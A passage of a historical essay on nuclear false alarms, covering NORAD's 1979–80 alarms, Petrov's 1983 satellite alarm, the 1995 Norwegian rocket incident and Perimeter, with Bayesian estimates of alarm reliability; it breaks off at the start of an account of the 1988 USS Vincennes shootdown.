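| Did nuclear forces go on higher alert? | No | Union of Concerned Scientists: missile crews went to the highest alert and bomber crews boarded. Kimball: bomber and missile forces went on full alert |

The missile counts are compatible if the larger one includes missiles launched from land. The disagreement about timing is more serious. The two accounts that give eight minutes differ by little more than the word "no", but they are opposed on whether NORAD judged that an attack was under way. If it did, its commander made that judgment after the conference had dismissed the attack and while the satellites and radars were showing nothing. NORAD's briefers also told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the outset. More likely,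 the conference dismissed the attack within six minutes and NORAD formally assessed at eight minutes that there was no attack. But the words in the Archive's headline are quoted from a document, so the question remains open.

Brown's account of the alert level has the advantage of being early and specific. He told the president that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered an increased alert for American nuclear forces. Bomber crews certainly started their engines in June 1980, and later writers may have confused the two events. But Brown was also reassuring a president who was annoyed with him. Carter wrote on the memo that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately", and the deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, called Brown's explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could work out what had happened. *National Security Policy*, a collection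 of Carter administration documents from the Office of the Historian, includes both remarks.

### 28 May to 6 June 1980

On 28 May 1980, the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the alternate command center briefly showed a different total. The warning disappeared before anyone ordered an alert, and NORAD began looking for a technical fault. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Carter about this alarm and the two that followed.

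The same fault returned at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June and lasted much longer. The table combines timings from Brown, the senators and a NORAD chronology by Budura (1980) in *3/6 June False Indications*.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two missiles from submarines, and the count soon jumps to 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines |
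| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles, apparently from BMEWS |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer opens a display conference. Shortly afterwards it shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already |
| About 25 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| About 27 | Atlantic Command wrongly reports that it also has signs of submarine missiles |
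| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC's officers telephoned NORAD soon after the first display, and NORAD told them it had no sign of any launch. This check was useful because NORAD's screen received its information by another route, which the fault did not affect. The direct feeds from the satellites and radars showed nothing either. The displayed attack made no sense, and each command post saw a different one. Hart and Goldwater found that all the posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong.

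The alarm nevertheless went on for half an hour, partly because of the procedure for ending it. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but convening it automatically triggered other actions. Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft left after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed up for several hours. The president's emergency aircraft had also taxied into position, but the watch officer held it there, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), the national security adviser, sent to Brown. The senators' account does not mention this aircraft.

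Carter asked what had triggered the display. Brzezinski told him in *Missile Warning Incident* (1980) that the cause was still unknown two days after the alarm, and that the Pentagon was worried enough to put William Perry, its head of research, in charge of a much wider review.

NORAD installed software to catch a repeat of the error and ran its computers in the same arrangement as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the suspected fault. The computers were still connected to SAC, which was responsible for launching bombers. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. The new software failed to stop the false data, SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and bomber crews started their engines for the second time in four days. This time the Pentagon held only a display conference, which began two minutes after the false data first appeared. NORAD immediately said that it had no confidence in the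 data, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

### The faulty chip

Engineers traced the June alarms to a 46-cent integrated circuit in a communications multiplexer, a device that put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. The multiplexer had no part in deciding whether there was an attack.

NORAD continuously sent messages over its lines to check that they worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. The faulty circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, so 000 could become 002 or 200, indicating two or 200 incoming missiles. The errors also affected different command posts at random, which is why their screens disagreed.

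GAO put more of the blame on the design, because the software didn't adequately check outgoing warnings. Nobody at NORAD could see what the other posts were receiving. The test message had the same format as a real warning, but with zeros in it, so a single wrong digit was enough to turn it into a warning of an attack.

The diagnosis of a faulty chip was not entirely certain. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Engineers who examined the chip ruled out tarnish on its pins but still concluded that it had caused the June alarms.

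### Brzezinski's telephone call

The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates's memoir, *From the Shadows* (1996), which the National Security Archive quotes. Gates had worked on Carter's National Security Council staff and heard the story from Zbigniew Brzezinski. At three in the morning, Odom telephoned Brzezinski to say that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate, so he asked for confirmation before calling him. Odom called back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski expected everyone to be dead within half an hour, so he didn't wake his wife. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

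The documents do not establish whether the telephone calls in Gates's story took place on 9 November 1979 or 3 June 1980. The National Security Archive's 2012 account gives the November date, which fits Gates's explanation that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer. Several other details fit June better. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., the threat assessment conference took place shortly before 3 a.m., and the numbers on the screens, 200 or 220 and then 2,020, are close to those in the story. The Archive's later release also includes Odom's remark about the June conference, "I monitored the call last night – eerie". Gates was retelling someone else's memory many years later, and he may have combined the telephone calls from one alarm with the explanation for the other.

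### How much one alarm was worth

The senators' figures make it possible to apply Bayes' rule to a real warning system, although one number still has to be a guess. There were 147 possible threats in the 547 days from January 1979 to June 1980, or about 0.27 a day. With the attack risk and detection rate from the earlier invented example, one in 100,000 a day and 99 in 100, the chance that a particular alarm was real would be

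$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.27} \approx \frac{1}{27{,}000}$$

Suppose a second, independent sensor would also detect 99 of 100 real attacks but wrongly confirm only one false alarm in 1,000. Its confirmation would multiply the odds of an attack relative to a false alarm by 990, raising the chance that the alarm is real to about one in 28, so the alarm would still probably be false. In a severe crisis, with the daily chance of attack at one in 1,000, the same evidence would make an attack probable.

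| Evidence | Ordinary day (1 in 100,000) | Severe crisis (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, before any check | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 270 |
| The second sensor confirms it | 1 in 28 | about 4 in 5 |
| The second sensor is working and sees nothing | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 27,000 |

The counts only loosely constrain the guessed base rate. If no attack occurs in 147 alarms, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one such alarm in 50 is real. The officers on duty knew much more than that from the political situation. A working sensor that detected nothing was also stronger evidence against an attack than this simple calculation assumes, because the satellites were unlikely to all miss a real attack of 2,000 missiles.

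Treating the second sensor as independent was reasonable for the November test data and the faulty chip, since neither had anything to do with infrared light or radar. It does not work for the Soviet training launch in March 1980, because a satellite and a radar could both correctly detect the same missile, and their agreement would not show where it was going. The officers had to wait for a better estimate of its path.

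### The chance of overlapping alarms

A false alarm would be harder to dismiss if another, unrelated one arrived while officers were still checking it. Suppose that each of the 147 possible threats took ten minutes to resolve and that they arrived at random. Two alarms overlap if they begin within ten minutes of each other, in either order, so any given pair has a chance of about 20 minutes in 787,680, the number of minutes in the 18 months. There are 10,731 possible pairs among 147 alarms, and the expected number of overlapping pairs is therefore about 0.272. The chance of at least one overlap is

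$$1 - e^{-0.272} \approx 0.24$$

or roughly one in four. It depends heavily on how long each alarm lasts. With five minutes per alarm the chance falls to 13 per cent, and with 30 minutes, about the length of the 3 June incident, it rises to 56 per cent.

The alarms did not arrive at random. One circuit caused three of them in ten days, and the Soviet navy could fire several missiles in one exercise, so overlaps were probably more likely than random timing would suggest. Most would still have been harmless. A second alarm would be taken for confirmation only if it came from a different kind of sensor and looked like part of the same attack. Such an overlap would be much rarer than one in four, but it would defeat the check everyone relied on.

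If the 3,703 routine conferences also lasted ten minutes each, they would have taken up about 70 minutes a day and kept one team busy for only 5 per cent of the time. By that measure, NORAD was far from overloaded. It was short of time only during the alarms, when hundreds or thousands of missiles appeared at once and bombers might have had only a few minutes to escape.

### The repairs

After November, NORAD no longer connected its test computer to the live system without first warning everyone concerned. It also built a separate $16 million test centre outside the mountain, having earlier failed to get funding for one. The centre began work in September 1980.

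In response to the June alarms, NORAD replaced the row of zeros with an ordinary communications test, so a wrong digit could no longer look like an attack. It added software that compared each outgoing message with its source data, and a display that let its staff see what the other posts were receiving. An alarm now sounded in NORAD's command post whenever a message reporting missiles went out. Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sending computer calculates a number from a message's contents and attaches it. The receiving computer repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the numbers differ.

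In the meantime NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which lacked some of the displays its staff used to assess an attack in detail. The command posts kept a secure telephone line between them, called "Voice Tell", open at all times so that officers in one could immediately tell the others to ignore a false display. On 13 June the Pentagon held a conference call with the commands to make sure they all understood the new procedures, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980).

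SAC also changed its rule. Its duty officer had previously sent crews to their aircraft on any indication of an attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. As Budura describes the rule, SAC would wait until NORAD expressed at least medium confidence in the warning or the direct data supported it.

SAC's old rule made sense because bombers on the ground might have had only minutes to get away, and starting their engines on weak evidence did little harm and was easy to reverse. The new rule reduced false starts but left the bombers less time to escape. Brown also worried about the opposite error, and told Carter he wanted to be sure that repeated false alarms did not cause people to ignore a real one.

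Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the command posts had decided that the June data were wrong. They asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with false data, a harder problem that none of these repairs solved. Checklists would help under pressure, but the senators doubted that anyone could write one for every situation.

### The official verdict and its critics

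Brown told Carter after the November alarm that the systems had "worked as designed". In June, when machines had failed by themselves, he wrote that he considered the situation "very serious". But he still trusted the people who read the screens, and he told the president in a memo quoted by Time that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken based on ambiguous computer information". Hart and Goldwater agreed that the United States had not been close to launching a nuclear war, because people had corrected the electronic part of the system.

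In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy, a defence consultant who favours keeping land-based missiles, uses the senators' findings to argue that writers have exaggerated how near these incidents came to war. The evidence supports much of this, and it favours him on the narrow question of whether anyone was about to launch missiles. Officers doubted the November data within a minute and the June data within a few minutes. No bomber took off, and nobody convened a missile attack conference.

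But the verdict also depends on luck. Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which the National Security Archive summarises, that officials might have launched bombers or gone further if the Soviet Union had happened to test missiles during one of the false alarms, or if relations had been much worse. He thought that the alarms were symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system, and that officials avoided admitting these faults by blaming a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that tensions were low in November 1979, which made people sceptical from the start. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the following month.

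Sagan's criticism fits the events of June 1980 rather well. Hartinger had promised in March that safeguards would prevent a repetition. They did keep test data out of the display, but they gave no protection against a different fault in the same system three months later. NORAD had learned from November, though. It launched no fighters in June, and the president's emergency aircraft stayed on the ground.

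Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, made a different objection in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993). In the late 1970s, American war plans added an option to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way. Blair thought this weakened an important safeguard, the requirement to confirm that an attack was really happening. The human checks that worked in 1979 and 1980 took several minutes, and a plan to launch before enemy missiles land limits the time for such checks.

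Odom came to a similar view from inside the White House. After the alarm of 6 June he proposed an outside commission, because he did not think the Joint Chiefs and SAC should review the problem alone. He also wanted a command system that could survive an attack and let the president respond at a time of his own choosing, rather than "in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD", as he put it in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*. With such a system, a false alarm would matter much less, since nobody would have to decide anything before seeing whether missiles arrived.

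Days after the November alarm, Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, who advised the Secretary of State on Soviet policy, thought the Soviets could hardly be blamed for worrying, and the "complacency" of American officials about false alerts disturbed him.

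An American precaution could look to Soviet observers like preparation for an attack. In June 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

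## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

When the Pentagon official hoped in June 1980 that Soviet missile warning was as secure as America's, half of the Soviet system barely worked. The Soviet Union was still building its early-warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"). Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, traced their history from orbital records and Russian memoirs in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002). He found that only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground. By the time engineers removed the charges in 1983, 11 of 31 satellites had blown themselves up.

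### How Oko looked for missiles

The Soviet Oko satellites looked sideways, past the edge of the Earth, because their sensors couldn't pick out a rocket's heat against the ground and clouds as American ones could. Each satellite followed an elongated orbit that took it from about 600 km up to nearly 40,000 km and back, twice a day. Near the top, it saw the American missile fields almost edge-on, so a missile that climbed high enough would appear as a bright point against black space. A telescope with a half-metre mirror gathered the infrared light, and a computer on the ground determined whether it came from a rocket. Smaller telescopes sent pictures that the operators could look at themselves.

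Each satellite had the right viewing geometry for only about six hours a day, so continuous cover needed at least four. The designers planned for nine so that several could watch at once, because direct sunlight or reflections from clouds could blind any one of them. Seven were working in September 1983, nine months after the military had formally accepted the system.

Looking sideways was also supposed to protect against sunlight, because the line of sight passed through enough air to absorb most of the infrared light reflected from below. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how this protection probably failed. High clouds sit above much of the absorbing air. They normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile fields and a satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. On the night of the alarm,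 such a line ran through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Different clouds would have reflected the sunlight one after another, which would look like a series of launches.

This reconstruction is an informed guess, but it fits the official investigation, which reportedly blamed the software for misreading the signal in difficult lighting.

### The decision window in 1983

Soviet leaders thought they might have very little time to respond to a missile attack. In January 1983, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov told a West German politician that the Pershing II missiles NATO was about to deploy could arrive in "close to six minutes". The National Security Archive (2018) published a Soviet summary of the conversation. The table compares his figure with the flight times of the other missiles and shows which sensors could have detected them.

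| Missile | Flight time | Could Oko see the launch? | Could radar see it coming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based, from the United States | about 30 minutes | Yes | Yes, perhaps 15 minutes before impact |
| Submarine-launched, from the North Atlantic to Moscow | 17 to 22 minutes | No | Yes |
| Pershing II, from West Germany | about 6 minutes, by Andropov's estimate | No | Engineers were adapting a Moscow missile-defence radar to cover the area |

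Forden and his co-authors, including Podvig, thought the satellites might double the warning of an attack from the United States from 15 minutes to 30. Podvig (2025) has since argued, in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, that the satellites could provide independent confirmation but couldn't give leaders more time to decide. The two positions are compatible if leaders would have waited for radar to confirm the attack before acting, because they would then have had only the last 15 minutes to decide, even with 30 minutes' warning.

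### Petrov's night

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the satellite control centre at Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow, on the night of 25 to 26 September 1983. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) retells his shift from *The Dead Hand*, a book by David Hoffman, a journalist who interviewed Petrov. After a quiet first few hours, a siren went off shortly after midnight and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red letters. The computer rated the report "high reliability". Over the next few minutes it reported more launches, five in all, and the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK".

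The system sent the alarm up the chain of command without waiting for Petrov, and it probably reached the General Staff. His later account suggests that officers there were telephoning him for more information. His crew tested the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. The operators watching the satellite's pictures saw no rocket, and no radar reported one.

The absence of a visible rocket in the pictures was useful evidence. The pictures came from the same satellite as the alarm, but they did not depend on the computer's analysis, which was what had gone wrong. The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence than most retellings suggest. The radars could not have detected a missile from Montana until about 15 minutes after launch, so before then they would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real.

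Petrov reported that the alarm was false, although he was not certain. He gave several reasons afterwards. He thought a surprise attack unlikely even in a tense year, and he distrusted the satellites, which were new and had raised false alarms before. He had also learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, this was his main reason.

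That reason is stronger than it may look. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attack that night was one in 1,000, the level used above for a severe crisis, and that the new satellites falsely reported launches on one night in 100. A report of launches would then have about one chance in 11 of being true. Now add the number. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show only a few, the odds of an attack against a false alarm become

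$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.01}{0.01 \times 1} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

The estimated odds of a real attack depend heavily on the assumption that it would be massive. An officer who thought that half of all attacks might start small would put the odds at about one in 20, which few people would consider safe. But a small first strike on the leadership would more likely have come from submarines or from Europe, because Oko could not detect launches there. Five missiles from Montana would have given the Soviet Union half an hour's warning and left almost all its weapons intact.

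A commission reported on the incident to the minister of defence, who had what one semi-official history calls a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer. Petrov believed that the investigators had tried to make him the scapegoat for equipment that the military had rushed into service. From 1984 the Soviet Union also kept a satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic to observe the missile fields from a different direction, so a reflection that caused a false alarm on one satellite was unlikely to cause one on the other.

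### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

Podvig, who has studied the incident extensively, disputes the popular account that Petrov was the last barrier between a computer error and a Soviet missile launch. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," he told Korducki.

Petrov's centre was at the bottom of the system. Above it were the command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces, and then the General Staff. Each could assess the alarm and pass it on without Petrov's permission. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, its duty officer would have set up a conference call with the political leader, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. They could have issued a "preliminary command", which would have connected the system for sending launch orders to the missiles. In peacetime that system physically could not transmit them.

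The General Staff would then have waited for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could order a launch only after that, and they could also choose not to. Podvig cites an interview with Gennady Khromov, who knew the history of the Soviet strategic forces, as suggesting that the leaders might have treated a single missile or even a single explosion as an accident and not retaliated.

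The Soviet Union considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. Its planners expected enough missiles to survive an attack, and the range of its radars was too short to give much warning. In the early 1980s it began preparing to launch while an attack was still going on, but that plan still required explosions before any launch.

Earlier mistakes suggest that officers treated alarms with suspicion. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, and told nobody. The General Staff received warning of a missile attack from China. The early-warning army cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed missiles were due to land, and nobody began the retaliation procedure. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 missile command centres an order to go on combat alert.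 One obeyed, and the others realised that the order was a mistake.

Podvig's case has weaknesses, some of which he acknowledges. Hardly any Soviet documents on these accidents are available, so he relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In 2000 he and his co-authors wrote that it was "unclear what launch authority arrangements were in place" in 1983. He is now much more confident. The later interviews and books he cites justify some of that confidence, but they describe how the procedure was supposed to work, and nobody ever tested it with leaders who believed an attack was coming.

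The best reply to him is that the people on the conference call might have taken the alarm more seriously than Petrov did. Chatham House argues that with so much distrust between the two sides, the alarm could easily have led to retaliation. Three and a half weeks earlier, Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Petrov dismissed the alarm partly because he thought nobody would attack without warning, but Andropov was less sure. Anatoly Dobrynin, who served several Soviet leaders as ambassador in Washington, thought Andropov was probably the only one of them who believed an attack could come at any moment.

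As head of the KGB, Andropov had started Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear strike. A directive of February 1983 gave KGB stations 20 tasks, including reporting on blood banks, shelters and the activities of church leaders. The National Security Archive calls many of the indicators very poor, though others, such as activity at missile depots, might have been useful. In the terms used earlier, RYaN was a detector with a very low threshold, and the people who read its reports already expected war.

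Soviet fear peaked after Petrov's alarm. In November NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer 83, and Soviet missile units went on combat alert. The defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, complained that such exercises were becoming hard to tell from real preparations, but the Archive found no evidence that the Soviet Union was about to launch its weapons.

Podvig is probably right that a launch was very unlikely in September, because several people above Petrov would have had to make the same mistake and then ignore the absence of explosions. But if Petrov had confirmed the report, a frightened leadership might have issued the preliminary command, which would have removed a physical safeguard during a false alarm. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), which Podvig runs, adds that the satellites' designers were proud that a computer made the assessment instead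 of a person, so it took courage for a lieutenant colonel to tell his superiors that the computer was wrong. The popular story leaves this out.

### The Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995

Eleven years later, the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia's relations with the West were friendly. At about 06:24 Greenwich time, American and Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was much larger than any previously launched from the site. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,450 km, in full view of the Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk, near the Norwegian border.

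Norway had announced the launch about a month earlier, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* reports that dozens of countries, including Russia, received notice. The notice did not reach the radar crew, for reasons that are unknown.

The rocket looked to the crew like an American Trident missile. Bruce Blair explained in the PBS Frontline interview *bruce blair* that American submarines sometimes patrolled the Norwegian Sea, and a Trident launched from there could reach Moscow quickly. It might have been the first shot of an attack on the leadership. Blair said he believed, but did not know, that the radar saw one object become several as the rocket dropped its used stages, as it would with a Trident.

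The crew reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. A duty general received the alert on a terminal called Krokus and passed it to the highest level, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. He may have feared that even one missile could explode high above Russia and disable its electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. If so, he could not rely on the reasoning that had helped Petrov, that a mass attack was unlikely to start with so few missiles, because a single missile could plausibly be used to blind Russia before such an attack.

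Russia's Oko satellites could help only a little. The constellation was at or near full strength that winter, so it could have shown that no missiles were rising from the American missile fields, but it could not detect launches at sea. The launch was real, as the Soviet training launch of March 1980 had been, so the officers needed either a better estimate of the rocket's path or Norway's notice of the launch.

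Blair said that the confusion lasted up to eight minutes, and that Russian procedure allowed ten to detect an attack, assess it and decide what to do. By then the officers could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

### How dangerous was it?

The next day, according to the Nuclear Museum, President Boris Yeltsin told reporters that he had used his "little black case" for the first time. He meant the Cheget, a portable terminal that connects Russia's leaders to the General Staff and lets them authorise the use of nuclear weapons. He said he had contacted the military commanders at once and followed the rocket's path from beginning to end.

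Most accounts accept that the Cheget nuclear briefcases were activated during the alarm on 25 January, but Podvig doubts it. He found no disinterested source with knowledge of the system who would confirm it. Some evidence also suggests that officers demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the next day. Podvig's source for that is a 2014 message from Blair, who had told PBS years earlier that the General Staff activated the briefcases during the alarm. Yeltsin also had a motive to exaggerate, since his army was fighting a disastrous war in Chechnya and the story showed him in command. In the first press report of the incident, the Interfax news agency wrongly said that Russia had shot the rocket down, and it withdrew the story about an hour later.

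Accounts of how dangerous the 1995 rocket launch was vary widely. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, has said that Russia almost launched a nuclear attack. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told Congress in 1996 that there had been less than a full alert, and described Russia's response as "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness". The Russian military insisted that its system had stopped the alarm exactly as it should, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*.

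The serious disagreement, between Blair and Podvig, is over whether the decline of Russia's warning system in the 1990s made an accident more likely. Both accept that the radars and satellites were wearing out and that Russia had little money to repair them. Blair thought this raised the risk. Russia could no longer afford to keep many submarines at sea or mobile missiles hidden in forests, so it would have to launch quickly or lose its weapons, and it would be relying on worse information. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, replied that the commanders knew how bad the information was, had never depended on it, and expected any war to follow hours or days of rising tension in which they could prepare.

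The events of 1995 fit Podvig's view somewhat better. By Blair's account, the General Staff ordered some increase in readiness but did not send mobile missiles out of their garages or load warheads onto bombers. There is no account of Yeltsin issuing the preliminary command. Even if he did open the briefcase, under the procedure Podvig describes he could have used it only to connect the system until there was an explosion. But Blair said that the calm political situation had made the incident less dangerous. In a crisis, the period of tension that Podvig's commanders expected would already have begun, so they would have lost one of their main reasons for disbelieving an alarm.

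### Perimeter and the argument for waiting

Under a plan to wait for explosions, the first ones might kill the people who have to give the launch order. In the 1980s the Soviet Union addressed this risk with a system called Perimeter. Its command missiles would fly over the country and transmit the order directly to the silos, bypassing headquarters that the attack might have destroyed.

According to Podvig, the leaders' preliminary command would also empower a reserve command post to order a launch, but only if the post detected nuclear explosions and established that it had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff. The National Security Archive describes a few officers deep in a bunker who would fire the command missiles once the conditions were met.

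Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that this system was never fully automatic, although writers often call it the "Dead Hand" and imagine a machine that would launch by itself. Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would switch on in a crisis after warning the enemy, but too few leaders supported it. How much freedom the officers in the bunker had is unknown.

The argument for such a system is close to the one Odom made after the American alarms of 1980. A leader who knows that others can still retaliate after his death is under less pressure to launch on a warning alone. Retaliation did not require many Soviet weapons to survive. According to one document that Podvig cites, only about 15 per cent of the mobile launchers were expected to survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

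Blair was uneasy about leaving launch orders to a few people and so much automation. The officers in the bunker would have had a part in the decision, but almost nothing to judge by except the conditions themselves. Those conditions are also less independent than they appear, because a single accidental or terrorist explosion in Moscow could both set off the detonation sensors and cut off the leadership. Requiring a preliminary command guards against this, since the reserve post has no authority without one. But leaders are most likely to issue it in a crisis, when a mistake would be hardest to recognise.

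The argument for waiting also applies only as long as Russia intends to wait. In its 2020 nuclear doctrine, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were on their way to Russia or its allies. A 2024 revision added mass launches of aircraft and other weapons, and does not explicitly require the attack to be nuclear. Podvig thinks the reasons that led Soviet planners to reject launch on warning have not changed, so Russia may have written this mainly to make opponents uncertain. But if Russia has changed its procedures to match the doctrine, a false alarm today would be more dangerous than the one in 1983.

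### Launch notices and shared warning data

Norway updated its notification procedures after 1995. Under the main agreement between the nuclear powers, signed in 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, promised each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine. The agreement did not cover research rockets launched from Norway. The many countries that have joined the voluntary Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 are expected to announce their launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets.

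Attempts to share the warning data itself made less progress. Over New Year 2000, Russian officers sat with Americans at a base in Colorado in case computers that misread the date produced a false alarm. That June, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would exchange data from their satellites and radars. In 1995 such a centre could have given the Russians a second opinion within minutes. The Moscow centre never opened, partly because the two governments could not agree on who would pay taxes and who would be liable for accidents.

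In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. New START expired in February 2026. The 1988 agreement is separate and did not end with it, though that does not prove both governments still send every notice they promised.

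## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the captain of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* had less than four minutes to judge an aircraft coming towards him from Iran. He could fire in self-defence on his own authority, whereas in the Soviet and Russian alarms several levels of command stood between a false warning and a missile launch. He mistook the aircraft, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

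Most of what is known about those minutes comes from Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Fogarty compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony and found that the two often disagreed.

### USS Stark and the rules for firing first

American warships were in the Persian Gulf to protect tankers during the war between Iran and Iraq. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake and killed 37 sailors. The frigate never fired at the aircraft. In the terms used earlier, this was a miss, and afterwards the Navy lowered its threshold. Under revised rules, captains did not have to wait to be shot at. A standing order for the region read, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Crews also had to label every aircraft that took off from Iran "unknown, assumed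 enemy".

The crew of *Vincennes* had more specific reasons to expect trouble. In late June Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters shared with airliners. Intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday and of pilots training for suicide missions. In April, Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airport during a battle with American ships in the same waters.

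Recent experience also suggested that an unidentified aircraft was likely to be military. Between 2 June and 2 July, American ships radioed challenges to 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners. But crews chose which aircraft to challenge, so these figures were a poor guide to the traffic as a whole. In one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single air traffic control area in the region.

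### What Aegis did and what it left to the crew

*Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that linked a powerful radar to computers and missiles. It could track many contacts at once, calculate each one's course, speed and height, share this data with other ships, and guide missiles to the contacts the crew chose to attack. It could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The radar operators could not judge a contact's size either, although an F-14 is barely a third as big as an Airbus. A Navy officer told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that Aegis was "all automatic with one exception", which was identification and recognition.

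The crew worked in the combat information center, a darkened room with four large screens. The screens showed a map with a symbol for each contact, a line for its speed and direction, and a short label, but they could not show its current altitude. Someone had to select the contact and read its altitude on a small display at his own console. To learn whether the aircraft was climbing, he had to remember that number and check again.

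Captain Will Rogers kept his own screen on the Iranian gunboats he was fighting. He relied for the air picture on an adviser beside him, Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, whom he trusted completely. Rogers had created this arrangement for the Gulf, and it left the usual air-defence coordinator, an inexperienced officer, working largely as a console operator. Lustig was supposed to check the reports, but he had little time to do it because he also had to keep headquarters informed by radio about both the boats and the aircraft.

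### From take-off to launch

Earlier that morning, one of the boats had fired at the ship's helicopter, and that confrontation led to the gun battle. *Vincennes* and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* opened fire at 06:43 Greenwich time. Flight 655 took off four minutes later. The table gives distances from *Vincennes* in nautical miles. Most of the altitudes come from the ship's tapes.

| Greenwich time | Distance | Altitude in feet | What happened |
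|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the airliner over the runway, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
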